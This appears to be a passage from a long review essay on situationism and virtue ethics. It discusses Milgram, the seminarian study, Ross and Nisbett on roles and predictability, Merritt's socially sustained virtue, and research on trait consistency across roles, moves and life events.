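Doris has two answers. The first is that conduct still counts, since nobody would admire a man whose moral perceptions were excellent but who behaved no better than average. The second is that situations also affect what people notice. Some of the hurried seminarians said afterwards that they had not seen the man in the doorway as calling for a moral decision. If being late can keep people from seeing that a situation calls for a moral decision, then a virtue of perception is no more robust than a virtue of action.

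Kamtekar's suggestion also does not fit the behaviour of many of Milgram's volunteers. A person whose conduct makes sense by her own standards should be fairly calm about it, but these people sweated, trembled and begged the experimenter to stop. *Character, Attitude and Disposition* (Webber, 2013) discusses a further situationist answer, that automatic processes rather than the subjects' own values produced their behaviour. That would explain the distress, but it is also the part of the situationist case that relies most on the kind of research that has since been called into question.

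The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver offer a simpler explanation. They think people in these experiments were confused and afraid of embarrassment, and didn't realise how strongly that fear affected them. Someone who runs to help a screaming woman while a stranger calmly reads may look foolish. This explanation refers to ordinary mental states, so it doesn't support the idea that situations move people mechanically. But Doris can accept the explanation, because a person who will leave someone in pain to avoid looking silly doesn't have the virtue of compassion.

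Some philosophers, including Snow and Russell, have used Mischel and Shoda's theory of if–then signatures to describe virtue as a network of beliefs, feelings and goals. Such a network could amount to a trait, but the theory doesn't imply that the trait will be good or that it will operate outside a narrow range of situations. Doris and Harman could therefore also accept that such traits exist.

### One test per person

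Each of these experiments put each person in a situation only once, so they are odd evidence of how consistent anyone is. Sreenivasan, in *Errors about errors* (2002), accepts the data for the sake of argument but objects that researchers testing for traits ignored how the person saw the situation and counted behaviour only loosely relevant to the trait. They also overlooked, on this view, that a virtue is a disposition to respond well, which does not always mean responding as the researchers had in mind.

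Suppose Petra walks past the man in the doorway because she thinks he is drunk and wants to be left alone. She may be mistaken, but we can't infer that she is indifferent to people she knows are ill. Similarly, Luis could still be compassionate even though he fails to pick up a stranger's papers, because compassion doesn't require him to help every time someone drops something.

The situationist can answer the objection about single tests with a little arithmetic. Suppose a share *g* of the population is compassionate, and compassionate people do the right thing in any situation that calls for compassion with probability *p*. Then at least *g* × *p* of the people in every such situation will do the right thing, even if nobody else ever does. It follows that

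*g* ≤ (share who did the right thing) / *p*

In Milgram's study, 35% refused at some stage. If *p* is .9, no more than about 39% of people can be compassionate. If compassion requires stopping as soon as the victim demands to be released, which only 17.5% did, the limit is about 19%. By the same reasoning, few people can be cruel, because hardly anyone gave the maximum shock when Milgram let the volunteers choose the level. A single test can therefore show that a robust trait is uncommon, but not who has it.

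The arithmetic does not address Sreenivasan's other points. The limit holds only if the participants thought the situation called for compassion and compassion required the act that the researchers counted. Taken at face value, the dime study gives a limit of about 4%, but this means little if picking up papers is optional. The seminarians' 10% rate of helping gives a limit of 11%, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be as high as 45%, in which case half of all seminarians could be compassionate. Milgram's limit is the hardest to dispute, but it is only as good as our evidence that the volunteers believed the shocks were real.

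### Traits that are neither virtues nor vices

Miller agrees that most people lack the traditional virtues, but he thinks they have mixed traits, which are global rather than local and contain both good and bad dispositions. Guilt or a good mood may readily move someone to help, and fear of embarrassment may just as readily hold the same person back. That person will behave very differently in different situations, but the same few dispositions will influence their behaviour in all of them.

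On this view, inconsistent helping rules out compassion but not other global traits. Doris and Harman can reply that this is enough for their argument, since their target was virtue. They can also ask how a mixed trait differs from a set of local traits under a single name. Miller could answer that his account makes predictions about new situations. If fear of embarrassment keeps someone from helping, he should become more helpful in private, including in situations where no one has observed him before. A list of local traits gives no reason to expect that.

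The evidence on whether people are like this comes from studies of mood, guilt and helping, and Alfano's complaint about small samples applies to many of them. Tom Bates and Pauline Kleingeld are more pessimistic than Miller. They argue that Doris and Harman were too quick to rule out the possibility that most people have vices. Milgram's volunteers were hardly cruel, given how they behaved when they could choose the shock level themselves, but cowardice would explain much of what they did.

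### Doris's later position

Doris also changed his emphasis. In the 1998 paper he mostly attacked the psychology behind virtue ethics. *Lack of Character* (Doris, 2002) still begins with the seminarians and the dime, but by the end he is mainly asking whether virtue ethics is of any practical use to people who lack virtues. In a 2010 chapter, Doris, Harman and Maria Merritt stressed how slight the influences on moral failure seem to be. That claim is much less convincing now, because it depends on studies like the one with the dime.

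*Character Trouble* (2022) collects and updates Doris's work on personality and moral agency. Jason D'Cruz (2024), reviewing the book, notes the irony that moral philosophers began to take psychology seriously just as psychology entered its replication crisis. *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble* (Romero 2025) describes Doris's updated view as the claim that character traits have a surprisingly limited influence on behaviour across diverse situations. This claim is about the size of effects and no longer depends on any one experiment.

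Romero finds the updated view compelling but objects to Doris's use of Jacob Cohen's conventional labels to support it. Under these labels, a correlation of .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large. Romero thinks they obscure how much an effect matters in practice. The same problem arose with Mischel's .30. The word "surprisingly" is easier to defend, because it describes the influence of traits relative to what people expect. Kunda and Nisbett's study and the poor guesses of Milgram's respondents both support that comparison.

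### The weakest premise

The third premise, that people do not behave with the consistency virtue requires, is still fairly well supported without the dime study, because neither Milgram's results nor the low correlations between different kinds of honest or conscientious behaviour depend on it. Some recent writers are more optimistic. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes moral dispositions as "fairly consistent" across situations and over time. But a disposition can be fairly consistent by the standards of personality psychology and still fall far short of the consistency Aristotle had in mind.

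The second premise, that someone with a global trait would have acted differently in these experiments, has lost more support. The dime study was valuable to Doris and Harman because it made this premise hard to deny. A defender of virtue can describe the late seminarian as keeping a promise, the obedient volunteer as trusting a scientist, and the silent bystander as taking a calm stranger for a sign that nothing is wrong, but nobody can give a similar reason why an empty coin slot should matter. Without the dime and priming studies, the remaining evidence mostly concerns influences that a person with real concern for others might take into account, though often giving them far too much weight. Someone can fail under such pressure and still have a lasting concern for others that affects their conduct in many other situations.

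If a virtue must hold up under almost any pressure, the premise is safe and the argument works, but Plato and Aristotle would have accepted its conclusion. If a virtue may sometimes fail, as low-fidelity virtues do, testing the premise requires researchers to observe the same people repeatedly in several kinds of situation and find out how those people understood each one. The summer-camp study came fairly close to this design, but it mainly measured aggression in troubled children, not compassion in adults.

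## The view that roles and surroundings keep conduct stable

If broad traits are as weak as Doris and Harman think, it is unclear why people can rely on one another as much as they do. Nadia's colleagues plan the morning assuming she will be at the handover, and she nearly always is. One explanation, older than the philosophers' dispute, is that we usually see a person in the same role, among the same people, who expect the same things of her. On this view, her conduct stays regular because her surroundings do, and we attribute the regularity to her character.

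Experimenters had shown that people act differently when the situation changes. On this view, situations also explain why people mostly act the same from week to week, since their situations mostly stay the same. The view fits both the low correlations that Newcomb found between different situations at camp and the high ones that Epstein found between odd and even days of the same month.

### From Goffman to Ross and Nisbett

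Sociologists held this view before psychologists did. In *Interaction Ritual*, a collection of essays first published in 1967, Goffman (1982) assumes that students of interaction should examine how the acts of people in each other's presence fit together, rather than the individual and his psychology, though he still asks what people in general must be like to take part. In one essay, he describes how a person who presents himself in a certain way, say as an expert, then has to keep it up or be embarrassed. The others usually help him because his failure would embarrass them too, so some of the consistency we see in him comes from them.

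Howard Becker, another sociologist, applied a similar idea to whole lives in a 1964 paper, "Personal Change in Adult Life". He used two processes to explain why adults change or stay the same. The first is "situational adjustment", in which people who enter a new situation learn what they must do to get on in it and become the kind of person it requires. Becker had seen this among medical students, who arrived meaning to learn everything and soon settled for learning what they thought their teachers wanted. The second is commitment, which means that people would lose a lot by stopping what they have been doing, so they may stay the same even when their situation changes. Becker objected to colleagues who assumed that a deep and nearly fixed core governs each adult, because they then had to explain away any large change in later life.

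Mischel brought a related point into the psychologists' debate late in his 1968 book. Doris cites him for it when arguing that the regularity of ordinary life is not a problem for situationists. People mostly encounter a fairly structured range of situations, so even someone with only local traits will not behave haphazardly.

Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett made the fullest case in *The Person and the Situation* (1991), which also appeared in Russian as *Человек и ситуация* (1999). They open the relevant chapter with a confession. After several chapters on how little consistency researchers have found, they still believe that the clown in their freshman dormitory, the shy computer genius and the bully who terrorised the third grade were really different people, who mostly behaved as everyone expected. They try to reconcile this belief with the research by making two claims: that consistent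 behaviour in real life need not come from traits, and that we can predict people without their being consistent across situations. (They say that none of their arguments is new, and credit Goffman and Allport among others.)

The main idea of this view is that everyday life confounds persons with situations. Two causes are confounded when they vary together, so an observer cannot tell which one is responsible. An experimenter can separate them by putting different people into the same situation, but outside the laboratory we hardly ever see a taxi driver doing a church volunteer's work, or the reverse.

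### What holds conduct steady

The most direct influence is what other people demand of someone in a role, and how they respond when those demands aren't met. If Nadia is late for the handover, the night pharmacist cannot go home and will tell her so. If she is often late, her manager will give her a formal warning. Anyone else in the post would face the same pressure.

Ross and Nisbett show how this can mislead an observer by comparing Jane, who drives a taxi in Manhattan, with Sally, who spends the day helping a clergyman's wife with the Easter flowers. Jane snaps at people twice, swears several times and once nearly comes to blows. Sally gives one snort that might be annoyance and mutters twice after knocking flowers on the floor. No sensible person would conclude that Jane is more aggressive by nature. Watching them for another month would not help, because their surroundings would stay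 the same. This limits Epstein's method, because averaging removes none of the difference between driving a taxi and arranging flowers.

Students can find it hard to judge a teacher's personality because they usually see the teacher only in the classroom. *The Fundamental Attribution Error*, a textbook chapter, asks readers whether their psychology instructor is shy or outgoing. Anyone teaching a class has to be outgoing, but the same instructor may feel shy at professional meetings.

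This ignorance is harmless for most purposes. Ross and Nisbett point out that we will correctly expect professors to act like professors whether we think the job makes them do it or they were born that way. Mistakes show up only when the role changes. If a congresswoman speaks as a liberal mainly because her district is liberal, a voter who credits her convictions will predict her speeches correctly until she joins the cabinet and no longer needs the district. They compare this to everyday physics. Most people wrongly believe that an object dropped by someone moving forward falls straight down, and they get through life without trouble. But bomber crews in the First World War had to overcome the urge to wait until they were directly above the target to drop their bombs.

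People also behave more consistently in front of the same audience. Goffman observed that people try to keep their audiences apart, so that those who see them in one role do not see them in another. He quotes George Orwell's recollection of an assistant head waiter who cursed an apprentice at the dining-room door for breaking a bottle of wine, then went through it and was bowing to a customer seconds later. His behaviour was as predictable to the kitchen staff as to the customers, who could have dined there for years and seen only his gracious side.

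The effect is hard to notice because observers are part of the situation that shapes the behaviour they see. Either Ross or Nisbett, then a graduate student, complained that the police in London and New York treated students rudely. The president of the London Chamber of Commerce did not believe him, since he had always found the police polite. The week before, they had stopped his Rolls-Royce to tell him that a rear light was broken. He was probably right about every policeman he had met, but he could not see how they behaved towards people who looked less wealthy.

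An audience's expectations can even produce the behaviour that seems to confirm them. In an experiment published in 1977 by Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid, men talked by telephone to women they had not met. Each man had first seen a photograph, supposedly of his partner, that showed either an attractive or an unattractive woman. Ross and Nisbett report that other people, who heard only the women's half of the conversation and knew nothing about the photographs, judged the women friendlier and more likeable when the men believed they were attractive. The effects were not large but were consistent. However, each woman spoke to only one man on one occasion, so the experiment shows only that expectations can shape conduct in a short conversation. The idea that a lifetime of similar treatment produces a lasting manner is an inference.

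Unlike an audience, a reputation can reach people who have never seen the conduct themselves. It gives people a reason not to depart from their usual conduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grocer could gain £5 by giving a customer short weight, with a 1% chance that the customer finds out and tells the neighbours, after which the grocer would lose £2,000 in trade. The expected loss is £20, so the grocer does better by being honest. A grocer whom everyone already thinks a cheat has no such trade to lose, and gets little credit for one honest sale. Both will tend to go on as before, even if they care equally about honesty. A bad reputation also affects how people interpret what someone does. Ross and Nisbett recall that when the third-grade bully sat quietly at the edge of the playground, the others assumed that he was in a bad mood or planning something, not that he had become gentler.

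Reputation could also produce consistency across situations, which a fixed role or audience does not do by itself. If Nadia's friends knew her colleagues, people at the hospital might hear that she is late to restaurants, and she would have a reason to be punctual in both places. This suggests that people would be more consistent in a village, where the same neighbours see them at work, in church and in the pub, than in a city where their audiences never meet. The studies of schoolchildren, campers and college students described earlier did not test this.

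Commitments make it harder for people to change what they do. Ross and Nisbett give the example of a dinner guest who they are confident will come, though they may not know whether she is sociable, how busy she is or whether she likes dinner parties. She has accepted the invitation, said that morning that she would bring two bottles of Cabernet, and not rung to cancel. Among people they know, that is enough to predict that she will come. People often help others to predict their behaviour by announcing what they will do and then doing it.

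In 1960, Becker explained how a commitment can hold someone who has made no promise. A person makes a "side bet" when she links another interest to a consistent line of activity, often just by taking part in an organisation. In one of his examples, a man who has recently started a job is offered a better one. He turns it down because people distrust those who change jobs too often, and he has unintentionally staked his reputation on staying for a year or so. Similarly, an employee may stay because she would lose her pension by leaving. Someone can also adjust so thoroughly to one position that she becomes unfit for others.

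Becker saw that the idea could become circular if the only evidence of a man's commitment to his job is that he stays in it, and Mischel later said much the same of traits. Researchers therefore have to measure the side bets separately from the behaviour.

Tests of Becker's side-bet theory have been disappointing. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) describes a 1990 meta-analysis in which Cohen and Lowenberg combined 50 studies of the theory and found little support for it, though they thought the studies had severe limitations, including in how they measured commitment. *Construct Validity of Measures of Becker's Side Bet Theory* (2000) reports the results of a new 32-item questionnaire given to 327 MBA students who had jobs. The answers fell into five groups, three of which closely matched kinds of side bet that Becker had described: bureaucratic arrangements, adjustment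 to a social position, and concerns outside work. Employees' scores for adjustment to their position were also related to how helpful and rule-abiding they were at work, after the researchers had allowed for other kinds of commitment. Workers therefore seem to recognise Becker's side bets, but a survey of this kind cannot show that the bets keep anyone's behaviour the same over time, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

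Finally, some situations leave little room for choice. Mischel argued in the 1970s that a situation is strong when everyone interprets it in the same way, agrees on what to do, has enough reason to do it and is able to. At a red traffic light, cautious and reckless drivers both stop. A yellow light is a weaker situation, and reckless drivers are more likely to accelerate. If a person spends most of her day in strong situations, one can predict most of what she does without knowing anything about her.

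In a 2009 review, William Cooper and Michael Withey argued that psychologists treated it as an established fact that personality matters less in strong situations, but had little direct evidence for it. Some evidence does support the claim, including the findings of Monson and colleagues on introversion and extraversion described earlier. Rustin Meyer and colleagues, also in 2009, combined studies of many occupations and found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in jobs that constrain workers less. But Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler reported in 2017 that the strength of the situation made no reliable difference to how much narcissists promoted themselves. The reasoning also becomes circular if a researcher calls a situation strong because everybody in it behaved alike.

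Strong situations make everyone behave alike, whereas most of the debate is about whether differences between people persist from one situation to another. If every driver stops at a red light, there are no differences between them to correlate. Roles and reputations vary from person to person, so they can keep one person reliably more punctual or polite than another, a pattern that looks like a trait.

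### The experimenter and the acquaintance

A calculation with invented figures shows how an experimenter could find almost no consistency in people whose acquaintances find them quite consistent. Suppose the parts of behaviour from the first section have variances of .15 for the person part, V(*P*), .25 for the person-by-situation part, V(*PS*), and .60 for the noise, V(*E*), which add up to 1. Suppose each person also has a role that raises or lowers the behaviour by a fixed amount, as driving a taxi raises the amount of swearing. The variance due to these differences between roles, V(*R*), is .50, and the roles are assigned at random, so they are unrelated to what the people are like.

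The experimenter leaves roles out and puts everyone through the same two situations. Only the person part is common to both:

*r* = .15 / (.15 + .25 + .60) = .15

The acquaintance sees each person twice in that person's own role, and in the same kind of situation both times. The person part, the person-by-situation part and the role all carry over:

*r* = (.15 + .25 + .50) / (.15 + .25 + .60 + .50) = .90 / 1.50 = .60

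Two further cases help to show where the difference comes from.

| Who is observing | What carries over | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter, two different situations | *P* | .15 |
| Experimenter, the same situation twice | *P*, *PS* | .40 |
| Acquaintance, own role and same situation | *P*, *PS*, *R* | .60 |
| Acquaintance, different situation and a new role drawn at random | *P* | .10 |

If scores are normally distributed, the acquaintance who has noticed that one person is ruder than another will find the same person ruder next time in about 70% of pairs. The experimenter's figure is 55%. Both have observed correctly. But general character accounts for only a sixth of the consistency the acquaintance sees, and the role accounts for more than half, so she would be wrong to attribute all of it to character.

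More observation in the same setting makes this error easier to make. If the acquaintance averages ten meetings with each person, her averages will correlate .94 with the averages of the next ten, so she could reasonably feel that she knows these people very well. But if someone then reshuffled the roles and she saw each person once in a new situation, her ten-meeting averages would correlate only about .13 with what she saw.

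The example shows only that the two sets of findings can both be true. Nobody has measured the variance due to roles across people's whole lives, and if V(*R*) were .05, the acquaintance's figure would be .43, hardly more than the experimenter gets by repeating a situation. The example also assumes that roles are assigned at random. People partly choose their roles, and if rude people prefer driving taxis, some of the variance attributed to the role is due to the person.

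Ross and Nisbett add that in real life these influences usually act together. The role, the audience's expectations and the person's own promises all encourage the same behaviour, so we can misunderstand one of them and still predict correctly. A good experimenter removes as many of these influences as possible by hiding the fact that she is watching, letting nobody make promises and using subjects whose reputations are unknown to the others present. Those precautions are sensible for measuring traits, but they also remove much of what makes people predictable to their friends. Hartshorne and May tested whether children would cheat when they thought nobody would find out, and most adults spend little of their working day in that situation.

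### Virtue that depends on company

The philosopher Maria Merritt argued in 2000 that good character could be real and lasting without being self-sufficient. She accepts that what we call virtuous conduct probably depends, deeply and permanently, on particular relationships and settings, whose help she calls the "sustaining social contribution" to character. A man may be patient with his children partly because his wife is patient and his friends would be shocked if he were not. On Merritt's view, his patience can still be a virtue.

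Merritt concedes that virtue's dependence on other people is a problem for Aristotle, who expects a mature person's own motives to keep their virtue stable. It is much less of a problem for David Hume, who counted a quality as a virtue if it is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to others. A quality can be useful for forty years whether or not other people help to sustain it. This is a more direct answer to Doris and Harman than saying that virtue is rare, because it allows ordinary people to have some.

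From similar premises, Doris and Harman both conclude that people should look after their surroundings and rely less on strength of character. In Doris's example, a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. If you trust your own fidelity, you may accept and rely on it when the wine is finished. Doris thinks you would do better to decline in the morning, when declining is easy. Harman likewise thinks that staying away from places where people drink, and carrying no cigarettes, is better advice than developing willpower, and he applies the same reasoning to overeating. This advice is sound, but it only helps people who can foresee the difficult situation. Milgram's volunteers could not, because the advertisement they answered was for a study of memory.

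Alfano suggests changing what people expect of one another. If a group publicly calls someone honest, she may come to think of herself as honest, and she also knows that the others now expect honesty from her. Both give her a reason to live up to the description. He calls the result "factitious" virtue and compares it to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. His evidence includes a study that Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen published in 1975. Children in one Chicago classroom were told repeatedly that they were tidy, while those in another were told that they ought to be. The first group littered less afterwards, and still did when the researchers checked again later. This is encouraging, but each message was tested on only one class, so some of the difference could have come from the teachers or the classes themselves. Not littering is also very different from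 returning a stranger's wallet, and the method may stop working on people who know about it.

The obvious objection is that such virtue is not the person's own. If Nadia would steal drugs as soon as the hospital stopped counting them, the people who count them deserve the credit for her honesty. Plato made this point with a ring that makes its wearer invisible. A man who would steal while wearing it was never just, because only the fear of being caught had kept him from stealing.

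The objection is right about Nadia, but it doesn't apply equally to every kind of support. The count motivates her through fear, which has nothing to do with honesty. An accountant who cares about accurate figures, and whose colleagues care about them too, is in a different position. Working with them sustains a concern she already has, and without them she might slowly grow careless. We don't usually require a good quality to survive without support before we credit someone with it. A woman who would lose her French if she moved away from Paris still speaks French. It seems fair to ask whether a person acts from the right sort of concern, and whether she would notice and mind if she began to lose it. If she would mind, she has a better claim to the virtue than someone who would be relieved.

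Merritt's view still faces the difficulty that the same support can sustain bad conduct. A policeman in a corrupt station has colleagues who expect him to take bribes, a reputation for going along with them, and a great deal to lose by refusing. If he would have been honest at another station, and an honest officer from that station would have been corrupt at his, it is hard to see why one deserves more admiration than the other. A follower of Hume can answer that the honest officer's quality is useful and the corrupt officer's is harmful, whatever their causes. That gives us a good reason to want honest officers and honest stations, but it is a less satisfying account of what each man deserves. Anyone who thinks that virtue is chiefly about desert will side with Aristotle.

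### Whether a role belongs to the situation

Even people who accept the evidence about roles disagree over which side of the debate it supports. Greenwood (1993), reviewing *The Person and the Situation*, finds Ross and Nisbett's explanation of everyday predictability promising but thinks they were wrong to call it situational. Roles, he writes, are "rather more like dispositions than situational factors". Most people keep the same roles for a long time, and both they and others judge their conduct by those roles. A role affects a person's behaviour only because she accepts it, commits herself to it or at least goes along with it, although the role is not itself a feature of her.

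Greenwood also points out that roles differ from the factors in the famous experiments. Being late or having other bystanders around is supposed to affect priests, policemen and mothers in much the same way, while their roles are supposed to make them behave differently. He notes that Darley and Batson tested the effect of hurry only on seminarians, so their experiment cannot show how roles affect behaviour. That would require repeating it with student doctors, police officers and manual workers. Perhaps few in any group would stop when late, but with time to spare some groups would stop much more often than others. If so, Greenwood suggests, lateness is better described as interfering with conduct that people's roles otherwise govern. Ordinary people who explain an act by the person who did it might then not be far wrong, provided they are thinking of someone with a place in society rather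 than a set of isolated traits.

Ross and Nisbett stretch the word "situation". Earlier in their book it refers to things that last for minutes, such as an empty coin slot or a silent stranger, but they later apply it to careers, which last for decades. Evidence that brief situations have a powerful influence is not evidence about the influence of careers, though a reader could easily think it is.

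But there are also good reasons not to count a role as a disposition. If Nadia resigns, her replacement will be at the handover on time for much the same reasons she was, but won't inherit her sense of humour. Other people can also take a role away from her overnight, which they can't do with a disposition. Greenwood's phrase about going along with a role also covers very different cases. A nurse may have come to see patients' safety as her own concern, while a conscript may obey because he would otherwise be shot. Both have acquiesced in their roles, but only the nurse seems to have anything resembling a trait.

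A role's influence therefore has two parts. One is the demands and penalties that other people apply to anyone in the post. The other is the person's own acceptance of the role, which varies from one holder to another and may grow with time. Greenwood's disagreement with Ross and Nisbett is partly about words, since both sides think that people in stable roles behave predictably and that questionnaires about broad traits miss much of the reason. The remaining question is how much of the conduct depends on each part, which is a factual matter. If Nadia's punctuality at work depends on her manager, it should fade soon after he stops checking or she leaves the hospital. If she has made the standard her own, she should keep it for some time where nobody enforces it, and perhaps become more punctual outside work too.

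## What happens to conduct when roles and surroundings change

If roles, audiences and settings keep a person's behaviour consistent, that behaviour should change when the roles, audiences or settings change, and anyone with several roles should behave differently in each. This view would be less plausible if people mostly behaved the same way after moving to a new job or town, or if the same woman behaved in much the same way as an employee, a friend and a daughter.

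Trait researchers can easily accept that the army gets every recruit up at five, because the recruit who was tidiest at home may still be the tidiest in the barracks. They would have much more trouble if the recruits' ranking for tidiness at home did not help predict their ranking in the barracks.

### One person in several roles

Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997), in *Trait Self and True Self*, asked 193 students at the University of Rochester to rate themselves on the same 40 adjectives in five roles: student, employee, son or daughter, friend and romantic partner. The average ratings differed between roles in mostly predictable ways. The students rated themselves most conscientious as employees and least conscientious as friends, which is also Nadia's pattern. On a scale from 10 to 80, their extraversion averaged 54 as students and 64 as friends, a difference of about one point per adjective.

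People's rankings on each trait stayed fairly stable across roles. For each trait, the researchers treated the five roles like five questions on one test and calculated the reliability of the total, which ranged from .83 for agreeableness to .92 for openness. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these figures imply an average correlation between pairs of roles of about .49 to .70. Mischel and Peake had found a correlation of only .13 between different conscientious acts.

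Much of that gap probably comes from the method. The students rated all five roles in one sitting, and someone who thinks of herself as artistic will probably agree with that word every time. Within a single role, the adjectives for openness were only weakly related, with reliabilities of .50 to .60, yet openness had the highest reliability across roles. This suggests the students were partly repeating their answers to particular words.

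Other researchers have found the same mixture of change and consistency. In *One Personality, Multiple Selves* (1994), Brent Roberts and Eileen Donahue reported that middle-aged women described themselves differently in different roles, but that their descriptions were highly correlated across roles. In 1998, Donahue and Keith Harary studied how social roles affect Big Five self-ratings and called this mixture "patterned inconsistency".

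A role may also affect people by making them feel more or less free. Sheldon and colleagues asked the students questions such as whether they had freely chosen to be the way they were in each role. In roles that felt more authentic, students described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and open, and less neurotic. Students whose descriptions varied most from role to role reported more depression (*r* = .37) and lower self-esteem (−.42). These results suggest that some people who change a lot between roles do so because they feel they have to, although Mischel had argued that people get on better if they adapt to the situation.

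Ratings by other people avoid some of the problems with self-ratings. In *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups*, Malloy, Albright and colleagues (1997) asked 31 young adults to each nominate three relatives, three friends and three coworkers. The three groups had never met one another, so they could not have discussed the participant or seen the same behaviour. The correlations below show how far the groups agreed about which participants had more of a trait. The middle column averages five traits, including being outgoing and being on time.

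| Groups compared | Five traits | Being on time |
|---|---|---|
| Coworkers and family | .14 | .30 |
| Friends and coworkers | .34 | .51 |
| Family and friends | .25 | .49 |

People within each group agreed much better. But the participants expected all three groups to see them nearly the same way. Their guesses about how they came across correlated about .73 between groups. People therefore seem to overestimate how similarly different groups see them, which is another reason to distrust the high correlations in self-ratings.

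With only 31 participants, each figure in the table is very uncertain. A true correlation anywhere from about .2 to .7 could have produced the .51 for being on time. The groups may also have judged the same conduct differently. For example, a joke that seems outgoing to friends may seem rude to a grandmother. Malloy and colleagues also subtracted each group's average rating, because people may belong to groups that resemble one another. When they left the averages in, the correlations for the five traits rose from .14–.34 to .33–.49. The higher figures are the right ones if we want Luis's consistency to include the fact that his family and friends both tend to be late.

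Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait Enactments as Density Distributions*, asked whether people's average behaviour is stable only because they keep meeting the same situations. The stable averages in Fleeson's laboratory sessions, described earlier, are good evidence that recurring situations aren't the only reason, but they don't show how much surroundings add to stability outside the laboratory.

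### Similar situations and similar behaviour

Sharing a role is only one way situations can be alike. Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010), in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, tested whether people behave more alike in situations that have more in common. Sherman's dissertation, *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior* (2011), gives the full account. On four visits to the laboratory, 202 students wrote down what they had been doing at a set time the day before, such as taking an exam or making dinner with a boyfriend. They then sorted 81 statements about the situation, such as whether talking was expected, into nine piles from least to most characteristic, and did the same with 67 statements about their behaviour.

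To measure consistency, the researchers correlated a student's 67 behaviour scores in one situation with the same student's scores in another. These correlated .41. Scores from two different students still correlated .23 on average, because hardly anybody sabotages others and most people are fairly relaxed. A single student's situations were also more alike than those of different students (.33 against .20).

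Students who met more similar situations behaved much more consistently (*r* = .66). But the same person had rated the situation and the behaviour, one straight after the other, so a good mood or a habit of using certain piles could have influenced both. When independent judges instead rated each situation from the student's short written description, the correlation fell to .33. The judges' ratings avoid the shared mood, but a one-line description leaves out much of what the student was responding to, so the true effect is probably somewhere in between.

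Personality still mattered after the researchers accounted for how similar the situations were. Students higher in neuroticism were less consistent (−.20), while conscientiousness made no difference (.02). *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior* reports that employees who expressed their traits more consistently also behaved more consistently towards their organisation, partly because they saw their situations as more alike.

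### Soldiers who came home and students who moved

The best-known case of a large change in surroundings is the return of American soldiers from Vietnam, where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to get. The epidemiologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had left Vietnam in September 1971, some chosen because they had tested positive for drugs on departure. The approximate figures below are for the general sample.

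| | Before Vietnam | In Vietnam | First 8 to 12 months home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a narcotic | 10% | nearly half | 10% |
| Addicted | under 1% | 20% | 1% |

Narcotic use rose when the men arrived in Vietnam and fell to its old level when they left, as the surroundings view predicts. Only about 12% of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam became addicted again within three years of leaving. About half of all the men who had been addicted there used narcotics again, so they could evidently still find the drug.

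The men left the war, their units and the cheap heroin at the same time, and the army tested their urine before letting them fly home, so it is impossible to say which of these changes mattered. Comparing them with civilian addicts in treatment, most of whom relapsed, is also misleading, because people who can stop by themselves seldom seek treatment. Surroundings changed how many men used heroin, but the men's histories still helped predict which ones did. Those who had been in trouble or used drugs before joining up were more likely to use narcotics in Vietnam and afterwards.

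In a 2005 study, Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt looked at a milder change, students' moves to a new university. They asked the students about exercising, reading newspapers and watching television shortly before and after the move. Strong habits survived when the relevant part of the setting stayed the same, for instance when a student who used to read the paper with others still did so. When that part changed, the habits tended to break down, and in some cases students then acted on their current intentions.

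This only partly fits the surroundings view. The old setting had kept the habit going, but a change of setting sometimes gave the student's intentions more influence. Someone who goes to the gym because she passes it every day may stop when she moves, while someone who wants to exercise will look for another gym. The study relied on self-reports of three everyday activities, so it provides little evidence about honesty or kindness.

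### New jobs, marriages and children

Roles such as employee or parent last for years, so they might change broad traits and not only habits. On average, people become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable in early adulthood. In 2005 Brent Roberts, Dustin Wood and Jennifer Smith attributed this to social investment, in which people commit themselves to work, marriage and family and are rewarded in these roles for responsible and even-tempered conduct. The main rival explanation is that traits mature for biological reasons, whatever roles people take on.

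In 2013, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues compared almost 900,000 people in 62 countries and found that personality traits matured earlier where people took on adult roles earlier. This supports social investment theory, but the countries differed in many other ways, and the study did not follow anyone over time.

Studies that follow people over time give weaker support. In 2011 Jule Specht and colleagues analysed surveys of nearly 15,000 Germans, taken four years apart. People who started their first job became more conscientious and people who retired became less so, as we would expect if work sustained the trait. But new parents became slightly less conscientious, and people who married became less extraverted and less open. In 2016 Manon van Scheppingen and colleagues found little difference in trait change between Australians who became parents and similar people who did not.

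Military service changes a person's surroundings about as completely as any ordinary role. Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported in 2012 that young German men who did military training were less agreeable afterwards than those who did civilian service, and that the difference was still there five years later. If the men had behaved differently only because they were in barracks, the difference should have faded once they went to university or took civilian jobs. Roberts (1997), in *Plaster or plasticity*, followed 81 women and found that work experiences were unrelated to personality change between the ages of 21 and 27 but related to it later. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a role may need many years to affect a trait.

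In a 2023 meta-analysis, Janina Bühler and colleagues combined 44 studies of life events, with more than 120,000 participants. They found that changes in traits were small and depended on the event and the trait. For scale, a change of 0.2 standard deviations, which counts as small, would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile, a change that friends might not notice.

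Defenders of social investment can reply that people who go through the same event may differ in their commitment to the role. Two men may marry, and only one of them may put much effort into being a husband. This is reasonable, but researchers then have to measure the effort separately from the responsible conduct it is supposed to explain. Becker's idea of side bets raised the same difficulty.

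### Being watched

Reputation is easier to test, because an experimenter can change who finds out what someone did without changing the rest of the situation. In 2018 Alex Bradley, Claire Lawrence and Eamonn Ferguson combined 134 effects from studies of whether people are more generous or cooperative when others can observe them. The average correlation was .14, or 57% against 43% in the binomial display. The effect was larger when real observers were present than when people only felt watched, and larger in the laboratory than in the field or online.

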